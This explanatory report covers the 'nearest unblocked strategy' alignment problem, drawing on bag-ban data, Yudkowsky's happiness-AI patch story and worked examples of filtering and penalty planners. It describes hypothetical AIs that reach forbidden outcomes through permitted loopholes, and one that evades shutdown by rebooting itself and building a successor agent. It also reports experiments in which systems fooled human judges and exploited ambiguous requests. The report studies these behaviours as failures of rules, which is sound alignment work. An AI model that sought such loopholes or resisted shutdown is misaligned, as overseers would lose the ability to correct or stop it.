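# Nearest unblocked strategy: how a planner reaches a forbidden outcome by permitted actions

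## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Nearest unblocked strategy is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Designers see a system heading for a harmful result and forbid the behavior that leads there. The system avoids that behavior but keeps searching for ways to reach its goal, and finds a permitted behavior that does almost the same harm. Lawmakers regularly run into the same pattern, and one of the better-measured cases involves shopping bags.

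In 2015 Chicago barred chain stores from handing out disposable plastic bags at checkout. The aim was to curb the use of disposable bags, according to a memo from the University of Chicago, but the city exempted plastic bags at least 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) thick to encourage reuse. Jewel-Osco, Target and Walgreens responded by switching to bags that met the limit and were four times thicker than the old ones, Chicago magazine's *Is the ban effective?* reported. One independent grocer went from giving out 20,000 plastic bags a week to 10,500. If the new bags were the same size as the old, the grocer was giving out about twice as much plastic.

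Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Skipping the Bag*, studied the ban and its repeal, using suburban stores with no bag rule as a comparison. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research (2021), 82 percent of Chicago customers still used a disposable bag during the ban, either paper or thick plastic, which the ban did not cover. When the city repealed the ban, the share of customers using a disposable bag did not change. So the ban eliminated the thin bags it covered but had no visible effect on the overall use of disposable bags.

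### Terms

A *planner* is any system that searches possible courses of action for one that serves a goal. A car's route finder is a planner, and so is a grocery chain working out how its customers will carry their shopping home. The *permitted action set* is the set of options that remain after the forbidden ones are removed. For the Chicago chains, these options were to offer paper bags, thick plastic bags or no bags.

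Two common ways to build a prohibition into a planner are a filter and a penalty. A *filter* is a yes-or-no test that removes forbidden actions or plans, whatever they would achieve. A route finder that deletes a closed bridge from its map is applying a filter, and it will never use the bridge, however much time that would save. A *penalty* is a finite amount subtracted from a plan's score when the plan breaks a rule. A route finder might "avoid tolls" by adding twenty minutes to the estimated time of every toll road, but it would still choose a toll road that saves an hour.

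A *patch* is a prohibition that someone adds after noticing an unwanted plan. In Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Bag laws have gone through similar rounds. Oregon saw the trouble with California's 2.25-mil limit and set its own at 4 mils in 2019. Manufacturers "just went around that" by making a still thicker bag and labeling it reusable, the Oregon legislator Janeen Sollman told Grist, an environmental news outlet. California's own patch, in force since January 2026, is much broader. Stores may provide only paper bags at checkout, according to *Ban on Plastic Bags being Provided at Grocery Store Checkouts Takes Effect*, a release from Sen. Catherine Blakespear's office. The same release reports that the weight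 of grocery and merchandise bags Californians threw away rose from 157,385 tons in the year the state passed its first ban to 231,072 tons by 2022. That 47 percent rise is weaker evidence than the Chicago study, because it has no comparison group and because stores kept reusable bags out during the early part of the pandemic, as Chappell (2024) noted in *California's first plastic bag ban made things worse. Now it's trying again*.

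The thick bag is a *substitute*, a permitted plan that replaces a blocked one and achieves nearly the same outcome. *Erosion* happens when substitutes bring about the outcome a rule was meant to prevent, without anyone breaking the rule. Whether a case counts as erosion depends on what the rule was for. If Chicago's council had cared only about thin plastic film, its ban would have been a success, but measured against the aim of curbing disposable bags, the ban eroded almost completely.

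Two more terms describe the search itself. *Means-end search* is looking for actions that lead to a goal, whether or not the planner scores them numerically. Someone locked out of the house who tries the back door and then phones a neighbor with a spare key is doing means-end search. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search selects for plans that score well on its goal. A store buyer who takes the first lawful bag in the catalog applies little optimization pressure, while one who prices every bag on the market applies a lot and is more likely to end up with the thinnest bag the law allows.

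More pressure makes small gaps in a rule matter more. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give the example of an AI system that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours and it can come up with a wide range of new ways to make money, it will probably find some that it classifies as honest and we would not. A system that comes up with few ideas might never find one.

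### Filtering planners and penalty planners

The comparison between filters and penalties recurs throughout this report. To state it exactly, let V(a) be how well an action a serves the planner's goal, f the best forbidden action, and p the best permitted one.

A filtering planner discards f before comparing anything, and does p. It does p even if V(f) is a thousand times larger.

A penalty planner keeps f in the comparison but subtracts a cost c from its score. It therefore takes the forbidden action exactly when

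V(f) − V(p) > c.

Under California's first bag law, a store risked a fine of $1,000 a day for its first violation, rising to $5,000 a day from the third, according to *Single-Use Carryout Bag Ban*, an archived page from CalRecycle, the state's recycling agency. A store that treats fines purely as a cost and is certain to be caught will hand out thin bags if they are worth $1,500 a day more to it than the best lawful alternative. It pays the first fine and stops by the time the fine reaches $5,000. If thin bags are worth only $200 a day more, it obeys from the start. A store that works as a filtering planner obeys in both cases.

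The left side of the inequality is the margin by which breaking the rule beats the best permitted action. The better the permitted substitute, the smaller this margin, and the smaller the penalty needed to keep a penalty planner from breaking the rule. A perfect record of compliance may therefore show only that a good substitute was available. The penalty planner and the filtering planner choose differently only when the margin exceeds c, so if c is larger than any margin that could arise, they always make the same choices.

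The central question is whether erosion occurs only in a planner that weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the benefit, or also in one that just filters out forbidden actions. The first answer seems natural, because looking for loopholes seems typical of someone who weighs penalties, and a planner that cannot choose the forbidden action would seem to have nothing to weigh. (Moral philosophers use a related idea, the side constraint, which is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal.) If erosion requires penalties, designers should replace them with filters wherever they can. If it also occurs with filters, a filter protects only against the actions it describes, and replacing a penalty with a filter will not make a rule safer. Designers would then have to change the goal, redraw the permitted set or weaken the search.

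This cannot be settled from the Chicago figures, because a manager who had weighed the cost of the fine and a manager who would never consider breaking the law could both have ordered the thick bags. In February 2017 Chicago replaced the ban with a seven-cent tax, and disposable bag use fell sharply. This does not show that a price works better than a ban, because the tax also had a wider scope. It applied to all paper and plastic checkout bags, including the substitutes that the ban had left alone. Homonoff and colleagues attribute the weakness of bans to scope, since a rule may fail when close substitutes escape it.

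### Where the name comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment. The page, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is undated, so this report uses the year 2015, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give in their references. An earlier version was called "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", according to the revision history on the discussion forum LessWrong.

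Some changes in the text matter more than the change of name. The older wording described a programmer who tries to exclude a class of bad solutions either by penalizing them or by "adding a deontological prohibition", meaning a flat ban. It also ruled out the explanation that the system secretly wants the bad result. On Yudkowsky's account no such preference is needed, because once the highest-ranked options are blocked, the next-highest may be very similar to them.

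The later version opens with penalty terms and mentions other ways of excluding behavior only in passing. Its main illustration, about an AI told to make people happy and a growing list of banned drugs, uses penalties throughout. A reader could easily come away thinking that the problem belongs to penalties. Yet the conditions that Arbital sets out for it are wider. The system must choose actions for their consequences "or is conducting some other search" that can land on a similar option when the original is blocked. Nothing there requires that breaking the rule have a price. Armstrong's post likewise names both methods, adding constraints and altering the reward, and calls them similar without arguing the point. (Armstrong later commented that the post no longer really reflected his views, without saying which parts.)

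### Replacement, resemblance and edge

Yudkowsky's page describes the next-best option as "very similar" to the blocked one, and elsewhere as making "the minimum adjustment necessary" to escape the penalty. The older summary calls it a solution that "barely avoids the block". These phrases combine three claims that can be true or false independently.

*Replacement* is the claim that when a plan is blocked, the planner carries out another plan for the same goal. It requires only that the planner keep searching and that the permitted set contain a plan that works. Replacement was the norm in Chicago, as the 82 percent figure shows.

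*Resemblance* is the claim that the new plan is like the old one. Armstrong offers a reason to expect this. The blocked behavior was probably high-value, or the system would not have been attempting it, so other high-value behaviors are likely to be close by. This assumes that similar plans have similar value. They often do. A slightly thicker bag, for example, carries groceries just as well. But a nearly correct combination does not open a safe, so a planner denied the correct one would have to try something quite different, such as a drill.

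We also need to specify how the plans are similar. Drilling the safe and dialing the combination are very different actions, but the money is gone either way. For erosion, the similarity that matters is in the outcomes, specifically in whatever feature made people want the rule. Paper bags are similar to thin plastic ones if the concern is disposable bags, but much less so if the concern is plastic.

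*Edge*, the strongest claim, is that the replacement sits right at the limit of what is permitted. The thick bags in Chicago fit this claim. They were "roughly just over" the ban's 2.25 mils, according to the Cato Institute summary, and contained five times as much plastic as a standard grocery bag. Plastic costs money, so a store that wants a lawful plastic bag has no reason to buy one thicker than the ban requires. Where going further past the limit has no drawback, the replacement can lie anywhere in the permitted set.

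Only a little over 4 percent of customers used a thick plastic bag during the ban, although the thick bags are the part of the story that people remember. The other disposable-bag users, more than three quarters of all customers, took paper bags, which are not a borderline case under a limit on the thickness of plastic. Erosion requires a replacement whose outcome resembles that of the blocked plan, so it can be nearly total even when very few people choose an option close to the limit.

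## The first statement: an AI that makes people happy and a growing list of banned drugs

In Arbital's example, programmers have managed to give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined in terms of the states of human brains. At first, it pursues that goal by organizing files, telling funny jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers make it smarter and add computing power. The AI now understands enough about the world to think of giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so.

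Yudkowsky assumes, in the programmers' favor, that they notice the plan before the AI acts on it, and that the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing its goal. They subtract 100 "utilons" (units of the AI's score) for any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans. Then the AI gets slightly smarter, which starts a cycle of new plans and new penalties.

| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next | What the patch left open |
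| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine | Every other drug |
| The AI giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs | Researching a new happiness drug | Drugs that nobody has listed |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Building an outside system to give people heroin | Other machines |
| Machines in general forcibly giving people heroin | Paying humans to do it | Human helpers |
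| Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will | An advertising campaign for heroin | Voluntary use |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Altering brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Happiness without a drug from outside |

After the sixth patch, the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage, and all seems well. The option of altering brains enters its plans only later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

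The patches get broader, but not in every respect. The third covers every psychoactive drug, but only if the AI itself administers it. The fourth extends to all machines but, as Yudkowsky words it, mentions only heroin, so a separate machine could still hand out cocaine. The fifth would cover too much, so the programmers have to adjust it to keep the AI from trying to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

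The last plan involves no drug, dealer or customer, so as an action it has little in common with the first. But both plans have a similar outcome, which is a brain flooded with opiates.

Yudkowsky also states the pattern in symbols. In round i, the AI has preferences U_i, and the best plan it can find is X_i, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P_i, which gives new preferences U_{i+1}, and the AI settles on a plan that seems acceptable. When its range of options next expands, the best plan under U_{i+1} is X_{i+1}, which closely resembles X_i and just avoids the penalty P_i. A programmer who tests the AI before its options expand will conclude that the patch worked, which is true for the options the AI has at that point.

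### Penalties that the AI never pays

All of these patches are penalties, but the AI never incurs one because it always finds a plan they don't cover. If the programmers had used filters instead, it would have moved on to the same substitutes in the same order.

The story arguably fits a filter better than a penalty. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many utilons a dose of heroin is worth to the AI. Suppose it is worth 500, and the best harmless plan is worth 10. With a penalty of 100, heroin still scores 400, so the AI breaks the rule and gives people heroin, and the story ends there. The AI goes back to taking out the garbage only if the penalty is so large that it works like a filter.

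This is still only a story, but there is a real case with absolute rules. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* brought up Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb led Lenat to consider using warships as tenders, so that a fresh ship could replace a damaged one at the front. The rules explicitly allowed this. The tournament's directors slowed the swap from 1982, but by Lenat's account their rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. The rules worked as filters, because a player couldn't make an illegal move by accepting a penalty. Lenat worked alongside the program, though, so the case doesn't show what Eurisko would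 have done alone.

### When the problem disappears

Yudkowsky expects the cycle to recur only under three conditions. One is that the AI chooses its plans by some kind of search.

Another is that the search takes place in a *rich domain*, one with too many relevant options for us to be sure we have described them all. We can't be sure of listing every alternative to heroin, for example. In tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), by contrast, if we forbid a program to play in the center, we can check the other eight squares and see that none lies on as many possible winning lines. The center lies on four, a corner on three, and the middle of a side on two.

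This applies to tic-tac-toe as an abstract game. *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than abstract Go, because physical players can make moves that aren't on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists such moves for chess, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching pieces while they look away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

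The remaining condition is that the AI has no exact specification of what we value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a chess program can have an exact definition of checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching what counts as a win. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an early, bad chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If we forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. The rules define winning just as exactly for this program, but its way of choosing moves doesn't match that definition.

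Yudkowsky argues that words like "weird" and "worthless" are short only for us. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that are safe to eat is extremely complicated to describe in terms of molecular biology. An AI that already had our full concept of "low-value" could follow an instruction to make people happy but not in weird, worthless ways, but one that had seen only a few labeled examples probably couldn't, because the examples leave too many features of the concept open.

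*Chaining the evil genie* argues that constraints can have loopholes, as long as the loopholes are so hard to use that the AI prefers another path. This works in the quiet stretches of Yudkowsky's story, when chores are the best plan the AI can find. But a loophole that is hard for the AI to use today may be easy after its next upgrade. The argument is stronger for a limited goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, because an AI that has reached the goal in an ordinary way gains nothing more from a loophole.

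### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as *patch-resistant* if most simple solutions will just make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable.

Patch resistance can come from the complexity of what we want, as in the happiness story, or from strategies that are useful for almost any goal. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI that can modify its own code. The AI deletes the function because it can achieve more if it stays on. The programmers penalize deletion by a million points, so the AI keeps the function but writes another that reboots it after shutdown. When they penalize operating after a shutdown, it builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is technically off. "Stay off" is a much simpler idea than "make people happy", but the patches still fail because none of them removes the AI's reason to keep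 working.

Arbital also compares patching with an episode from the history of AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless we learn that there was an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Researchers using first-order logic struggled to express this and devised ever more intricate rules for special cases. Causal models, which represent what causes what, express it compactly. So an endless series of patches may only mean that the designers lack the right tool. But such a compact tool may not exist for human values. If they consist of many independent parts, getting one part right doesn't help with the others.

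### Listing what is allowed

Yudkowsky recommends replacing a *blocklist*, which names the only forbidden strategies, with an *allowlist*, which names the only permitted ones. A coding agent that may run only approved commands, for example, works under an allowlist. The difference matters most when the AI gets smarter and thinks of new options. A blocklist permits each new option until someone objects, whereas an allowlist forbids it until someone approves it. An oversight in an allowlist usually blocks a useful action.

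But nobody can list every acceptable burrito, so the AI has to learn a category from approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the difficulty with a number example. Suppose someone tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" admits seven. The narrowest answer, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", is useless if you need a new example. The proposal is for the AI to learn a category that is simple but admits as little as possible.

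For burritos, this would spare us from listing poisons. An AI that learns the simplest rule separating burritos from other things has no reason to exclude poisoned ones. We could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it bad, but it might still allow ricin, and if we banned ricin, it might allow radioactive iodine. An AI that stays close to the approved burritos would avoid all three, if none of those burritos was poisonous. It would also prefer to buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, and could flag any unusual step for a human to check.

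It is less clear how much this would help with happiness. In one of Arbital's examples, a conservative AI whose goal is to produce smiles sticks to existing drugs "like heroin" and doesn't invent new ones. This kind of conservatism might rule out altered brains, but it wouldn't stop the first plan in Yudkowsky's story. To stop that plan, the allowlist would have to cover the means as well and leave out heroin. Even then, a strong enough search may find a dangerous plan that counts as conservative.

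### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's article on Arbital. He found the basic argument sensible but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize X and rule out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He argued that if we can't explicitly define what we want, we have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined goal. When AI researchers dismiss the problem, they may mean that they don't expect advanced AI to work that way.

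Yudkowsky had trouble finding the point on which they disagreed. He suggested that it was whether advanced AIs would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Christiano's alternative was an approval agent, which chooses the action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to maximize too, once someone worked out the design in more detail. An approval agent that searches a huge range of actions for the highest rating may find one that only looks good to the overseer. (He also promised to edit the article to make clear that the problem comes from this kind of search in a rich domain, which may be why its conditions are broader than its examples.)

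An experiment described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* supports Yudkowsky here. Researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked to the human judges like grasping. No one had written a goal for it to maximize. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects similar anecdotes from several branches of AI, including language models and artificial evolution. The collection can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out systems that worked as intended, but its examples make it hard to blame hand-written goals alone.

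### Learning from the patches

Stuart Armstrong proposed keeping the patches but having the AI generalize from them. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the cleaning robot should work out what its separate vase bans have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hoped an AI might also make much bigger leaps, such as inferring from "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk" that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of patches could teach that much, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate people instead.

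One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every color. Another replied that this helps only when the rule we want is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button, and an AI that learns this may go after the button. A third thought the vase patches were unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break everything else.

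*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a numerical example. A robot crossing a grid loses 1 point per turn until it reaches a flag, and 100 points if it runs over a baby. It avoids the baby but crushes some vases. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of something valuable. It estimates from a few labeled objects that people care about one object in six, and that each object they care about is worth a tenth as much as a baby. Running over an unknown object then loses an expected 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7 points. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

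The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. Suppose people really care about one object in three, but they first estimate one in twelve, then one in nine, before stopping at one in six. A robot that detects this upward pattern can estimate one in three right away. Each unknown object then carries a penalty of about 3.3 points, so a two-turn detour around one becomes worthwhile.

In this example the robot already knows what the separate objects are and has only one number to learn. The researcher Wei Dai asked how it could find a mistake that nobody had allowed for, such as a harmful kind of computation that its designers had confidently valued at zero. Armstrong conceded that the general version was "aspirational" and underdeveloped. Dai also pointed out that an AI with permanently vague goals could waste enormous resources unless people could shut it down, in which case most of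 the protection would come from the ability to shut it down. Armstrong was willing to accept some waste to avoid the likely failure of maximizing the wrong goal. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, saw a "nearest unblocked model" problem. The model that best predicts a person may be a microscopic simulation that doesn't represent their wishes. If we rule that out, the next-best model may be much the same.

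### Language models and the missing specification

Yudkowsky wrote before language models learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text. A current model will answer no if asked whether people drugged with opiates would be happy in the sense the programmers meant. Matthew Barnett wrote *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* in 2023, after GPT-4 had turned out to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He argued that human values had proved easier to specify than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected, since we can ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer. He added that he wasn't claiming they had thought AIs wouldn't understand human values.

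His argument weakens the claim that programmers would need endless patches just to convey what they mean, so the list of banned drugs looks dated. But a model can understand what people mean and still pursue a different goal.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this directly in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told models to keep as many gold rings, pencils or other objects as possible but to comply with the user's requests, and then had the user ask for "some". Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, generally even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, Llama answered correctly every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models tended to give more. The prompt set no penalty for refusing and just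 said that the model must comply. Llama did comply, but in a way that defeated the point of the request. All of these models are old by now. The researchers also gave them the goal of keeping the objects, so the experiment doesn't show that models look for loopholes on their own.

We could try to close the gap by making the model's judgment of human values the goal, so that a planner looks for whatever the model rates most highly. But a model that is right about every plan people normally consider can still be wrong about a strange plan that a powerful search finds. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites language models that were trained against a learned estimate of human preferences and produced text that scored very highly on the estimate but badly with human raters.

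## A planner that never weighs costs: a worked example

Suppose a delivery company's vans cut through Mill Street, past a primary school. The neighbors complain, and the town bans delivery vans from Mill Street. The company's route planner can choose from three plans. A plan's value is the minutes of driving it saves each day, and its harm is the average number of complaints it causes each week.

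| Plan | Route | Value | Harm | Under the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Mill Street | 100 | 10 | Forbidden |
| B | The lane behind the school | 98 | 9.8 | Permitted |
| C | The ring road | 60 | 0 | Permitted |

The planner has the values and the rule, but no data on complaints. We can give this problem to three kinds of planner.

The simplest such planner is a goal-tester. It goes through the plans in some order and stops at the first permitted one whose value is above a threshold, so it never compares plans with each other. With a threshold of 90, it chooses B, because A is banned and C falls short. With a threshold of 50, both B and C pass, so it takes whichever comes first. If the order is random, it takes B half the time.

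A maximizer with a filter deletes A from the list, compares the remaining scores, 98 and 60, and takes B. A maximizer with a penalty keeps A on the list but subtracts the penalty from its score.

| Planner | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Complaints a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-tester, threshold 90 | Deleted | Passes | Fails | B | 9.8 |
| Goal-tester, threshold 50 | Deleted | Passes | Passes | B or C | 9.8 or 0 |
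| Maximizer with a filter | Deleted | 98 | 60 | B | 9.8 |
| Maximizer, penalty 30 | 70 | 98 | 60 | B | 9.8 |
| Maximizer, penalty 1 | 99 | 98 | 60 | A | 10 |

Only the maximizer with the penalty of 1 breaks the rule. The maximizer with a filter obeys, and complaints fall by 2 percent. It assigns no penalty to breaking the rule, yet the rule loses almost all of its effect. The goal-tester with a threshold of 90 gets the same result without ranking the plans.

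Filters still have an advantage when the town patches the rules by banning vans from the lane too. The filtering maximizer moves to the ring road and the complaints stop. The maximizer with a penalty of 30 now gives Mill Street 70, the lane 68 and the ring road 60, so it goes back to Mill Street. Breaking the original ban would have gained it only 2 minutes while the lane was allowed, but now gains it 40. Even after obeying the first rule for a year, this planner would start breaking it on the day the second one came in. The filtering planner reaches the ring road only because we gave it three plans, and a real town would probably have another side street worth 97.

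Some current systems are built much like the maximizer with a filter. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, call such a filter a *shield*. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system takes the learner's chosen action if the shield allows it, and otherwise takes the best action the shield allows.

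### What each claim needs

The example combines replacement, resemblance and edge, which have different requirements.

To replace a forbidden plan with another, a planner needs only a goal test and a search that continues. Classical planning shows this well because its researchers forbid plans on purpose. A classical planner receives a description of the starting situation, a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and a goal. Any sequence of actions that reaches the goal counts as a plan. People often want several plans to choose from, so researchers take the plan the planner found, rewrite the task to exclude it, and run the planner again. The first planner to work this way dates from 2014, according to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026). A later one, Forbid-k, repeats this process, each time forbidding the plans already found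 and preserving all others, as *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes.

In this case, someone wants the patching cycle to continue. Many of these planners search for the lowest-cost plan, so they add up the costs of actions. But they assign no cost to breaking the prohibition, because the rewritten task excludes the forbidden plan.

*Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) describes one way to rewrite the task. The new task tracks whether the actions so far follow the forbidden plan, and it counts the goal as reached only after they have departed from it. A single departure can be enough, so the planner can return the same actions in a different order, the old plan with a useless action added, or the old plan with a loop in it. Researchers have had to define separate versions of the planning problem to exclude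 each kind of near-copy.

The number of near-copies can be very large. In *Some Orders Are Important*, Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted the optimal plans for a large set of standard test problems, then recounted them, ignoring differences in the order of actions where order didn't matter. In the most extreme case, about 4 million plans shrank to 8. Anyone forbidding those plans one at a time could go through hundreds of thousands of reorderings before reaching a really different plan.

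The new plan resembles the blocked one here because of the domain, where actions that don't interfere with each other can go in almost any order. More generally, resemblance requires either a domain where similar plans have similar effects or a search that stays close to where it started. A route planner that repairs a blocked route by changing one street at a time will probably try the lane behind the school before the ring road, even if it is a goal-tester that would accept either. A maximizer that examines routes in random order will also choose the lane, because it is nearly as fast as the blocked route. But a goal-tester with a threshold of 50 will take the ring road if that happens to be first on its list, even though it hardly resembles the blocked route.

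A planner is driven to the limit of what is permitted only if it ranks permitted plans by value and value keeps rising toward that limit. A planner that only tests whether a plan is worth more than 90 treats plans worth 91 and 98 the same.

### Limits on a sliding scale

To see when the best plan sits exactly on a limit, suppose the town drops the ban and instead limits how many van trips a day the company may make past the school. Let x be the average number of trips, and suppose they save

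V(x) = 20x − x²

minutes a day. The first trips save a lot of time, but later ones save less because the vans get in each other's way. V is highest at 10 trips, where it equals 100. Suppose also that each daily trip leads to one complaint a week.

If the town sets the limit at 12, the company makes 10 trips and the limit has no effect. If the town sets it at 9, the company makes 9. In general, the best permitted plan lies on the limit if the value has no peak strictly inside the permitted set, assuming that a best permitted plan exists and that value changes smoothly. If the best permitted plan were inside the limit, a small change in any direction would also be permitted, and none of these changes would improve the plan, so it would be a peak. This argument uses only comparisons among permitted plans, so it applies even to a planner that has no representation of penalties.

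A limit that holds the planner back in this way is a *binding constraint*. The best permitted plan sits exactly on it, and loosening it would improve the plan at a rate called the *shadow price*, or Lagrange multiplier. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain this with a firm that makes goods from limited supplies of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit of it, and it is zero if the firm has some left over. For the vans, the shadow price at a binding limit L is the slope of V there, which is 20 − 2L.

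| Limit on daily trips | Trips made | Minutes saved | Shadow price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 99 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 10 |

If the town loosened the limit from 9 to 9.1, the company would save about 0.2 more minutes, consistent with a shadow price of 2.

A planner that goes right up to a limit need not be weighing anything, even though we can calculate a shadow price for that limit. The shadow price is a fact about the problem, and the planner need not represent it. A program that tries every permitted number of trips in steps of 0.1 and keeps the best will choose 9 without ever calculating the shadow price of 2. Some optimization methods do compute shadow prices, but the best plan is the same whichever method finds it.

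The shadow price also measures how much loosening the rule would save, but it doesn't imply that the planner would break the rule for that saving. A planner with a filter at 9 trips has a shadow price of 2, yet it will not make a tenth trip however much that would save.

For a penalty planner, the penalty and the shadow price are related but can differ. Suppose the penalty for going over 9 trips is a flat 1.5 minutes, however large the excess. The planner could gain at most 1 minute by breaking the rule, which it would do by making 10 trips, so it obeys even though 1.5 is less than the shadow price. Now suppose the penalty applies to each trip over the limit. With a penalty of 1 minute per trip, the planner makes 9.5 trips, but any penalty above 2 minutes keeps it at 9. So the shadow price is how high a per-trip penalty has to be for the planner to behave as it would with a filter.

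A planner can also go right up to a limit without defeating its purpose. With a limit of 5, the planner reaches the limit exactly and complaints fall by half, which is presumably what the town wanted. This works because the town limited what causes the complaints. If the rule counted only trips along Mill Street, the planner could send the rest down the lane.

### How hard the planner searches

So far every planner has had the lane on its list. A real planner has to find it. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 plans a planner might generate is a substitute like B, and that it draws plans independently at random. The probability that n draws include at least one substitute is

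1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The probability of finding at least one substitute is about 9.5 percent for 100 draws, 63 percent for 1,000, and 99.995 percent for 10,000. If substitutes score higher than every harmless plan, a maximizer takes one whenever it finds one, so these are also the probabilities that the rule fails. A team that tests the planner with 100 draws will usually see it pick a harmless plan. With a hundred times as much computing power, the same planner with the same rule will almost certainly pick a substitute.

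Even a patch that removes nine out of ten substitutes doesn't help for long. After the patch, 1 plan in 10,000 is still a substitute, so 100,000 draws bring the probability of finding one back to 99.995 percent.

More search doesn't have this effect on every planner. Suppose 9 in 1,000 plans are innocent and clear a goal-tester's threshold, as does the 1 in 1,000 that is a substitute. The goal-tester stops at the first plan that passes. That plan is a substitute one time in ten, and a bigger search budget doesn't change that. This is part of the appeal of designs that choose at random among good plans. But if the threshold is so high that only substitutes pass, the goal-tester keeps drawing until it finds one, which takes 1,000 draws on average.

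Real planners rarely sample plans independently. A planner that starts from the blocked plan and tries small changes may find a nearby substitute much sooner than these figures suggest.

### Can a penalty be large enough to act as a filter?

In the three-plan problem, any penalty above 2 leads to the same choice as a filter. A penalty above 40 also ranks all three plans correctly, so the planner prefers even the ring road to Mill Street. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for sets of hard and soft instructions. Each violation carries a penalty, and the system picks the option with the lowest total. If the penalties for breaking all the soft instructions add up to at most C, then a penalty above C for each hard instruction guarantees that the chosen option breaks no hard instructions, as long as some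 option obeys all of the hard ones.

*SARC* (2026), which proposes a way of governing AI agents, gives a small example in which no finite penalty can reproduce a hard constraint. This is compatible with the result in *Finite Certificates*, which fixes the other costs first and then picks a penalty that exceeds them. If we have to fix the penalty first and the value of plans has no ceiling, some plan may be valuable enough to outweigh it. A penalty can also be too small when breaking the rule is unlikely. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule, even a penalty of a million points lowers its expected score by only one point. According to *SARC*, raising the penalty further eventually makes the reward signal hard to learn from, so its design keeps hard constraints out of the reward.

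A strict filter therefore corresponds to a penalty without any upper bound. Another way to describe it is as a *lexical ordering*, which ranks plans the way a dictionary ranks words. Write each plan as a pair of numbers, the first of which is 1 if the plan obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and the second of which is its value:

A = (0, 100), B = (1, 98), C = (1, 60).

The planner compares the first numbers and uses the second ones only to break a tie. A loses to both of the others, despite having the highest value. B and C tie on the first number, and B wins on the second. So even a planner that gives the rule absolute priority drives down the lane behind the school, because the rule doesn't distinguish between B and C.

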